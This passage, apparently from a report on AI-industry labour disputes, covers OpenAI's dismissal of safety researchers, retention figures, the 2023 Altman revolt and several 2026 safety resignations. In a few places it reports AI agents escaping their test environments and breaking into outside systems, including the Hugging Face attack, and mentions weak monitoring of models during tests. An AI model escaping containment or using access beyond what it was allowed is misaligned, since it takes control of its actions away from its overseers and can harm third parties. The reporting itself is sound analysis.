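Remaining staff have much the same problem as outsiders but more at stake, because they need to know what they can safely do themselves. A less precise explanation of a dismissal is likely to discourage more legitimate conduct. If a company says that it dismissed someone for sending model weights to a friend, colleagues will avoid doing that and carry on with everything else. If it says only that someone mishandled sensitive information, a cautious researcher may stop calling METR, leave a worry out of an email or decline to sign a letter.

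After the 2024 sit-ins, Sundar Pichai told Google staff that the company was not a place to "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics". He had good reason to condemn the obstruction of colleagues, but debating politics covers far more than that, so an employee thinking of signing a petition against a military contract could reasonably have felt that he meant them too.

Joel Brockner and colleagues found that employees who remained after layoffs reacted better when managers clearly explained the reasons. A dismissal for misconduct is harder to explain because an employer cannot discuss a named person's behaviour as freely as a fall in sales, but it can still clarify the rule. OpenAI could have told staff whether they may use disappearing messages with evaluators, who approves the sharing of documents, and what to do when an approval takes too long. The researchers asked for this kind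 of guidance in their letter.

Privacy is also a weaker reason for refusing to tell the dismissed employees themselves why they were dismissed. Written reasons would let them correct mistakes and decide whether to publish. Balesni publicly invited OpenAI to write to the three with any specific concerns, and predicted that it would not. Nolan (2026) concluded in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. Staff who investigate those incidents are among the few people who could contradict the companies.

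### How strong the evidence for a chilling effect is

The evidence that OpenAI's October dismissals silenced anyone is weak. It comes mainly from the three researchers, who have friends at the company but also a grievance. Wang wrote that the message to remaining staff was "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next". This describes how a colleague might see the dismissals, but doesn't show how many employees, if any, have stopped raising concerns.

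Daniel Kokotajlo spoke of a "chilling effect" at OpenAI in 2024, by which he meant pressure on people who wanted to publish research on the risks of highly capable AI, and the growing influence of the communications and lobbying teams over what they could publish (Fortune, 2024). That may silence people just as effectively, but it is not evidence that staff fell silent because they saw what had happened to a colleague.

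Research on whistleblowing in general supports the idea that fear keeps people quiet, with qualifications. In 2005, Jessica Mesmer-Magnus and Chockalingam Viswesvaran combined results from 26 samples with more than 18,000 people. Personal and workplace circumstances were better at predicting whether people said they would blow the whistle than whether they actually did. Surveys taken just after a dismissal may therefore exaggerate how many people will stay silent when they find something serious. In a 2010 survey of US federal employees, the Merit Systems Protection Board found that people deciding whether to report wrongdoing cared more about whether a report could do good, for example by saving lives, than about the personal consequences.

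OpenAI could test for a chilling effect fairly easily by comparing how many safety concerns employees raised in the three months before and after 1 October, and how many of those employees gave their names. It could also count meetings between its researchers and outside evaluators. A fall in both would be worrying, although fewer incidents or a new approval process might produce the same figures. An anonymous survey would help separate these explanations, especially if OpenAI had asked the same questions before the dismissals.

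### Trust and lost warnings

OpenAI defended the October dismissals by saying that its work requires "a high degree of trust", ABC News reported. This argument is serious because a company that gives safety researchers access to unreleased models, security flaws and board discussions must rely on them to keep secrets. Outside evaluation also depends on this trust. If executives think staff will tell METR more than the company agreed to share, they may restrict its access, so enforcing the rules could in principle make openness easier to sustain.

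But the company also needs its staff's trust, because they see problems first. Constantin reports that, according to the House Democrats' letter, two employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that testing had to move fast for the models to ship on time. In November 2026, the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleged that OpenAI also ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped. The state is suing over the attack, not the dismissals, and no court has yet tested its claims.

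Management heard those two employees' warning and judged that speed mattered more, so fear was not the problem in their case. Executives who ignore a warning may discourage the next one as much as a dismissal does, by convincing staff that speaking up is pointless. A researcher who has seen both a dismissal and an ignored warning has two reasons to keep quiet, and may be the only person who has noticed the next problem.

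In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) argues that the October dismissals show the danger of letting AI companies regulate themselves. Koch founded AIWI, but his conclusion does not depend on whether OpenAI retaliated. Even if all three researchers broke important rules, their work had included investigating OpenAI, and OpenAI investigated them, judged them and decided how much to reveal.

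Executives see the damage from a leak immediately and know roughly whom to blame, but they usually learn that a frightened employee withheld a warning only after an accident, if at all. They are therefore likely to underestimate how much an unexplained dismissal harms them. Dismissal may still be right for someone who deliberately gives away dangerous information. For an ambiguous breach by someone whose job is to talk to outsiders, a written warning and a clearer rule would protect most of the same secrets with much less risk of silencing colleagues.

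## Resignation and retention

Companies dismiss few critics, so most employees who object to a project have to decide for themselves whether to stay. The known counts of people who quit in protest are small, although coverage of them can give the impression that contested projects drive staff away in large numbers.

### Counting resignations

At least 12 people resigned from Google over Project Maven in 2018, compared with about 4,000 who signed the petition against it. Even fewer people publicly resigned over the disputes of 2026. Caitlin Kalinowski is the only person known by name to have left OpenAI over its Pentagon agreement. At Google, about 1,000 people signed the letter against classified work, and Sofia Liguori is the only signer known by name to have resigned since.

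These counts leave out anyone who left without protest. An engineer who dislikes a contract may accept an offer elsewhere and tell HR that it was time for a change. This is often sensible, since the engineer may need a reference, want to keep friends at the company or need its permission to sell shares.

The counts also cannot show that a project caused a departure. Suppose 10% of engineers leave a large technology company in an ordinary year. About 400 of the 4,000 Maven signers would then have left within a year whatever Google did. If 12% actually left, the project might have driven out another 80 people, nearly seven times the known number, but nobody outside Google could have distinguished them from the other 400. Google could have compared the signers with similar colleagues who did not sign, although the signers may have been unhappier to begin with.

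Research in other industries suggests that disagreement leads some employees to leave. Sekou Bermiss and Rory McDonald found in 2018 that employees of American private equity firms were more likely to leave if their political views differed from those prevailing at the firm. They studied employees' general political fit with their firm, not their reactions to a particular decision.

### Retention figures

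Company filings would be the best source for retention rates, but American securities rules do not require listed companies to publish them. Alphabet and Meta mainly report total headcount, which does not separate people who stayed from people who replaced them. OpenAI has not yet listed its shares.

Anthropic's S-1 shows that the company worries about losing people. It calls talent "one of our most important advantages", as quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it* (2026). According to Human Resources Director's *Anthropic IPO filing flags talent and AI vendor risks for HR leaders* (2026), the company also told investors that it relies heavily on its founders, executives and leading technical staff, and that rapid growth could damage the business by eroding its culture. Neither article mentions a retention rate.

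The available retention figures come from outside firms that track people's careers. Zeki Data, a British data company, counted how many research and advanced engineering staff each company hired for every one who left. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reported the results in August. The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) estimated the share of employees still at each company at the end of their second year.

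| Company | Still employed after two years (SignalFire) | Hires per departure (Zeki Data) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 in 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 in the third quarter of 2026 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 in 2025 |
| Meta | 64% | 3 in 2025 |

The SignalFire figures are actual retention rates, but they are old. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* explains that Anthropic's 80% refers to people who joined between 2021 and early 2023. Their second anniversaries all fell before the disputes of 2026, so the figure does not measure how staff reacted to the Pentagon contracts. Anthropic was also very small then, and a few more or fewer departures would have changed the rate noticeably.

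Meta's 64% retention rate does not distinguish layoffs from resignations. The company cut about 21,000 jobs in late 2022 and 2023, so some of the 36% who left were laid off.

Zeki's figures are more recent and cover the most relevant staff. Zeki used public information to follow 20,900 people at ten companies, leaving out managers, interns and non-technical employees. However, hires per departure is not a retention rate. Suppose two companies each start the year with 1,000 researchers and lose 100. If one hires 200 people and the other 2,200, their ratios are 2 and 22, even though they retained the same share of their researchers.

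A rough calculation can remove the effect of growth. If g is a company's annual growth and R is its number of hires per departure, then:

departures as a share of starting staff = g ÷ (R − 1)

Zeki puts the annual growth of research and engineering staff at 152% for Anthropic and 97% for OpenAI. Combined with the ratios, these rates imply departures of about 7% of starting staff at Anthropic and 21% at OpenAI. Both estimates are crude because the growth rates are averages since 2022, while the ratios are for 2025. They still suggest that technical staff were perhaps a third as likely to leave Anthropic as OpenAI. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, so the refusal cannot explain the difference.

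Short average tenure is even easier to misread, because rapid hiring lowers it whether or not people leave. The investor Paul Kedrosky estimated in November that the typical Anthropic employee had been there for about nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus*. A company with 2,000 employees that hired 3,000 more over nine months and lost nobody would also have a median tenure below nine months.

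### Pay, rival offers and start-ups

DeepMind is the best place to look for an effect of contested projects, because Zeki recorded a large fall there, from about 12 hires per departure in the second quarter of 2023 to about two by the third quarter of 2026. Google dropped its pledge on weapons during that period and signed the classified contract near the end of it.

Three current and two former DeepMind employees gave Nolan other explanations: cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, frustration with Google's position in the AI race, low morale and the appeal of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before they listed. A former engineer said that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research laboratory, and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". DeepMind had also made it harder to publish research. Nolan does not report any of the five mentioning military work,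 but they are too few to rule it out as a reason for leaving.

Of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% joined Anthropic, 21% Meta and 14% OpenAI. Someone protesting against Google's classified contract would have gained little by moving to OpenAI, which had signed one first, or to Meta, which lets American defence agencies use its Llama models. A move to Anthropic fits a protest better, but the motive could also have been financial, because Anthropic was about to list on the stock market.

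The timing of Jeff Dean's departure from Google is weak evidence that he left in protest. Dean, Google's chief scientist, had signed the court brief supporting Anthropic. He left in August 2026 after 27 years at the company, four months after it agreed to the classified contract. Nolan reports that he and three colleagues left to launch a start-up called Discovery Loop, and does not suggest that the contract influenced the decision. Investors were offering very large sums to researchers of this rank. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, raised $1.1 billion in his new company's first funding round.

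Thinking Machines, the start-up founded by former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, also lost several researchers in January 2026, at least one of them to OpenAI (Fortune, 2026). Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to do the reverse, according to a SignalFire report described by Fortune (2025). Objections to OpenAI might explain part of that imbalance, but so might the appeal of a younger company whose shares had further to rise.

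Anthropic's management believes that its mission keeps people from leaving for money. When Mark Zuckerberg made personal offers to leading researchers in 2025, Dario Amodei refused to match them because he thought it would be unfair to equally talented colleagues whom Meta had not approached. He said that employees were staying anyway, according to OODAloop, and Zeki's figures for that year are consistent with his account. But people who turned Meta down did not necessarily make a financial sacrifice. Anthropic ended its first day of trading in November 2026 with a market value of about $1.76 trillion, and its wages cost over $100,000 per employee per month (Hale, 2026, *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*).

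Anthropic's IPO will make motives for leaving harder to separate. Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* raises the possibility that newly rich staff will leave. Some may have had doubts for years and will be able to afford to resign over them. Others may just want a long holiday, and a retention rate would count both groups the same way.

### The threat to leave OpenAI in November 2023

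The largest threat of resignation at an AI company came after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, its chief executive, on Friday 17 November 2023. The board said he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors but gave no example. Greg Brockman resigned the same day, and over the weekend executives and investors pressed the board to bring Altman back. The board instead appointed Emmett Shear as interim chief executive, and Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new AI laboratory.

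By Monday, most of OpenAI's staff had signed a letter to the board, threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless all the directors resigned and reinstated him and Greg Brockman. More than 700 of the roughly 770 employees eventually signed.

Microsoft's offer made the threat credible. According to the letter, Microsoft had assured the signers that it had a job for every OpenAI employee, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, publicly promised to match their pay. The outside offer, O in the earlier inequality, rose for everyone on the same day. Each signature also made staying less attractive, because anyone who remained might be working at an almost empty company.

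The first people to sign a petition usually stand out, but once nine in ten employees had signed this one, those who had not were more exposed, especially if Altman came back. Some employees later told reporters that they had felt pressure to sign and did not want to work at Microsoft. The number of signatures therefore probably overstates how many people would have left, but the directors could not find out how many would leave without risking the company.

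Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Only one of the directors who had removed him, Adam D'Angelo, stayed on the new board.

The most successful employee revolt at an AI company was in support of its chief executive, Sam Altman of OpenAI. Staff revolted partly because they knew Altman and could see the company falling apart, while the board gave them hardly any reason to accept his dismissal. They also had money at stake, since OpenAI had been preparing to let them sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Even Ilya Sutskever, a director who had supported the dismissal, signed the employees' letter calling for Altman's return and said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

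Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that staff had believed OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that some feared retaliation if they did not support him. She was defending her own decision, but her account fits the pressure employees described. An outside law firm's review concluded in March 2024 that the board had acted because it no longer trusted Altman, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

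In 2023, OpenAI's employees, its dismissed chief executive and its largest investor, Microsoft, all wanted the same outcome, and Microsoft offered to hire all the staff. Employees opposing a military contract have never had these advantages. The episode is good evidence that a credible threat of mass resignation can force a board to give way within days, but much weaker evidence that employees could do the same to a chief executive who has investors' support.

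### February 2026: advertising at OpenAI and values at Anthropic

Researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic resigned publicly in the second week of February 2026. The two best-known cases had rather different causes, though *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) presented the resignations as a joint warning about risk.

Zoë Hitzig, an economist, left OpenAI after two years as a researcher there, as the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. She wrote in the New York Times that users had told the chatbot about their medical fears, relationships and religious beliefs, and that advertising built on those conversations could manipulate people in ways nobody yet understood. She did not consider advertising wrong in itself and accepted that AI was expensive to run. She expected the first advertisements to follow OpenAI's rules but feared that the need for revenue would gradually weaken those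 rules, as she thought had happened at Facebook.

OpenAI had already promised that advertisements would not influence ChatGPT's answers and that it would not sell users' data to advertisers. These promises addressed her immediate concerns, so the disagreement was about whether they would last. The company went ahead with the test.

When he resigned, Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, wrote to colleagues that the world was in peril from AI, biological weapons and other connected crises. He said he had repeatedly seen how hard it was "to truly let our values govern our actions", but he named no decision that Anthropic had got wrong. He planned to write and perhaps to study poetry. Anthropic thanked him for his work and pointed out that he had not been its head of safety, although some headlines had implied that he was.

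Hitzig's resignation gave OpenAI a specific objection that it could answer or act on, while Sharma's gave Anthropic very little to change. Sharma seems to have been unhappy about something broader than his employer, so his resignation should not be counted as a protest against a contested project.

### Jacob Coxon and the colleagues who stayed

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

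He thought OpenAI's staff had not really absorbed how much was at stake for civilisation. Anthropic's staff, in his view, understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible. He told Axios, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners."

Pay is unlikely to have motivated Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic before any of his stock had vested (Kanchwala, 2026, *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*). But he had worked there so briefly that he knew less about how the company made decisions than many of the people he was criticising.

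Some of those people agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, wrote that Coxon was right about what staff believed, and put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to find one. Samuel Marks, who leads a team that works on overseeing models, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He blamed the companies' decision to continue on commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

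Both men stayed, and Anthropic does not appear to have punished either of them. Their posts made it much harder to dismiss Coxon as a new employee who had misunderstood the company. The two men also kept their access to Anthropic's models and plans, which Coxon had lost by leaving.

Coxon's thread had 169 million views by 13 September, according to the blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). The post quotes Amodei's reply, which was unusual for a chief executive: "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." Amodei also published a plan under which Anthropic would keep building. He and Coxon accepted similar facts about the danger but disagreed over whether a careful company makes the race safer by taking part, a question no internal investigation could settle.

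It is hard to identify a decision that Coxon changed. Before he resigned, Anthropic and OpenAI had both taken steps to pause training while they investigated how their models had broken into outside systems. OpenAI had started training a more powerful model on 28 August. Later in September, Amodei and Altman joined Elon Musk in asking the industry to slow down. The attention Coxon attracted may have encouraged them, but so did the break-ins and the July letter.

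Coxon has continued to campaign from outside. On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he spoke to more than 100 protesters at its San Francisco headquarters. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reported that they wanted a ban on using AI to autonomously build more powerful AI. Former employees told Nolan that the company, which by then had more than 5,000 staff, had at times struggled to preserve its concern for safety. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic remained true to its vision and had tried to get companies to compete on safety. Amodei said the same day that business and political pressure would not set the pace of development.

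### David Robinson

David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches (The News International, 2026, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*). In an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October, he announced that he had resigned and wrote that OpenAI's "culture is broken". He repeated the phrase in an interview with NPR a week later (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

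Robinson objected to OpenAI's practice of iterative deployment, in which it releases a product, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards. He wrote that this guarantees periodic failures, and that "the scale of those failures is growing as systems get more capable", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns* (2026). He gave the break-in at Hugging Face as an example. He wanted AI developers to work with the rigour of nuclear plants, where operators cannot learn by having accidents, and thought the rush from one launch to the next left too little room for that.

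A reasonable defence of OpenAI's method is that some problems appear only when millions of people use a product, so a company that released nothing would not find them. This defence is strongest for failures that are small and easy to reverse. It does not help much with the kind of failure Robinson had in mind, in which a model escapes a test environment before release.

OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices. It also delayed a model release over safety concerns at about the time he left, according to Newsradio 600 KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026). Nothing reported so far connects his resignation to the delay or to the dismissal of the three safety researchers, which became public two days before his essay. Between the resignation and the dismissals, OpenAI lost four people with detailed knowledge of its safety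 work in less than a week.

### Whether safety-minded staff should leave

On 8 October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, published an appeal titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He was asking people to leave these companies altogether rather than move to a more careful one. Bengio runs LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safer kinds of AI, so he could point to an alternative but also had an interest in where people went after leaving.

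The history of Anthropic supports his wider condition. Its founders left OpenAI largely over safety, although personal conflicts also played a part. Five years later, Coxon accused both companies of racing. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knew considered Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". That opinion is extreme, and nobody has surveyed the people who hold it, but one of the most important protest departures in the industry did create another developer of powerful models. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on controlling very advanced AI, also resigned over safety in May 2024, complaining that it had taken second place to "shiny products", and joined Anthropic.

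People who stay can see unreleased models, read incident reports and object before a launch. They may also be better at it than whoever would take their place. This last argument is often the decisive one, and a simple comparison makes it easier to examine. Let s be what an employee adds to safety and c what the same employee adds to the speed of risky development. Let s′ and c′ be the same amounts for a replacement, and let x be the good the employee could do elsewhere. For someone who cares only about safety, staying is better if:

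(s − s′) − (c − c′) > x

The numbers below are invented.

| Employee | Safety gained by staying | Speed added by staying | Net value | Value elsewhere | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tester whose findings managers act on | 10 − 6 = 4 | 5 − 5 = 0 | 4 | 3 | Stay |
| The same tester, if managers ignore half of what any tester finds | 5 − 3 = 2 | 5 − 5 = 0 | 2 | 3 | Leave |
| The first tester, if the company cannot fill the job | 10 − 0 = 10 | 5 − 0 = 5 | 5 | 3 | Stay |
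| A pretraining researcher who is unusually good at the job | 2 − 1 = 1 | 10 − 8 = 2 | −1 | 3 | Leave |

Whether an employee should resign depends heavily on their job. Pretraining makes models more capable, so someone like Coxon has a stronger case for leaving than someone who tests for dangerous behaviour. A tester's case depends mainly on whether managers listen. Robinson's essay can be read as a judgement that managers no longer listened enough.

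The comparison leaves out that a resignation may persuade colleagues to follow, or to speak up as Hubinger and Marks did. If many safety-minded employees took Bengio's advice at once, the companies might be unable to replace them and have to slow down, or they might carry on with staff who worried less about safety. The result could depend on whether a company needs its safety team in order to sell to cautious customers or regards the team as an obstacle.

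Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a legal duty to balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. Staff who stay at Anthropic can also appeal to this duty. They cannot easily enforce it themselves, but they can remind directors of it as long as they remain close enough to the decisions to know when it is at stake.

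Both sides rely on claims that companies could check. Supporting the case for staying would require dated records of the launches that safety staff delayed or changed, and of the times executives overruled them. Many delayed or changed launches would be strong evidence against Bengio's position. OpenAI's executives overruled two employees who warned about poor monitoring months before the Hugging Face attack, according to the House Democrats' letter. This single case does not show how often executives overrule such warnings.

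The case for leaving needs evidence about replacements. If a company fills a safety post quickly and the new person finds as many problems, the resignation did little harm, and whatever the former employee does elsewhere is a gain. Robinson's old job offers an unusually public test because OpenAI publishes its launch reports. Outside experts could compare the tests described and failures disclosed in reports from before and after October 2026, although models are changing so fast that some differences would have nothing to do with the change of author.

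Independent interviews with former staff, about a year after they left, could help explain why they resigned. By then most people have less reason to flatter an old employer or a new one. The interviewer should ask what would have made them stay, and include people who left without saying anything in public.
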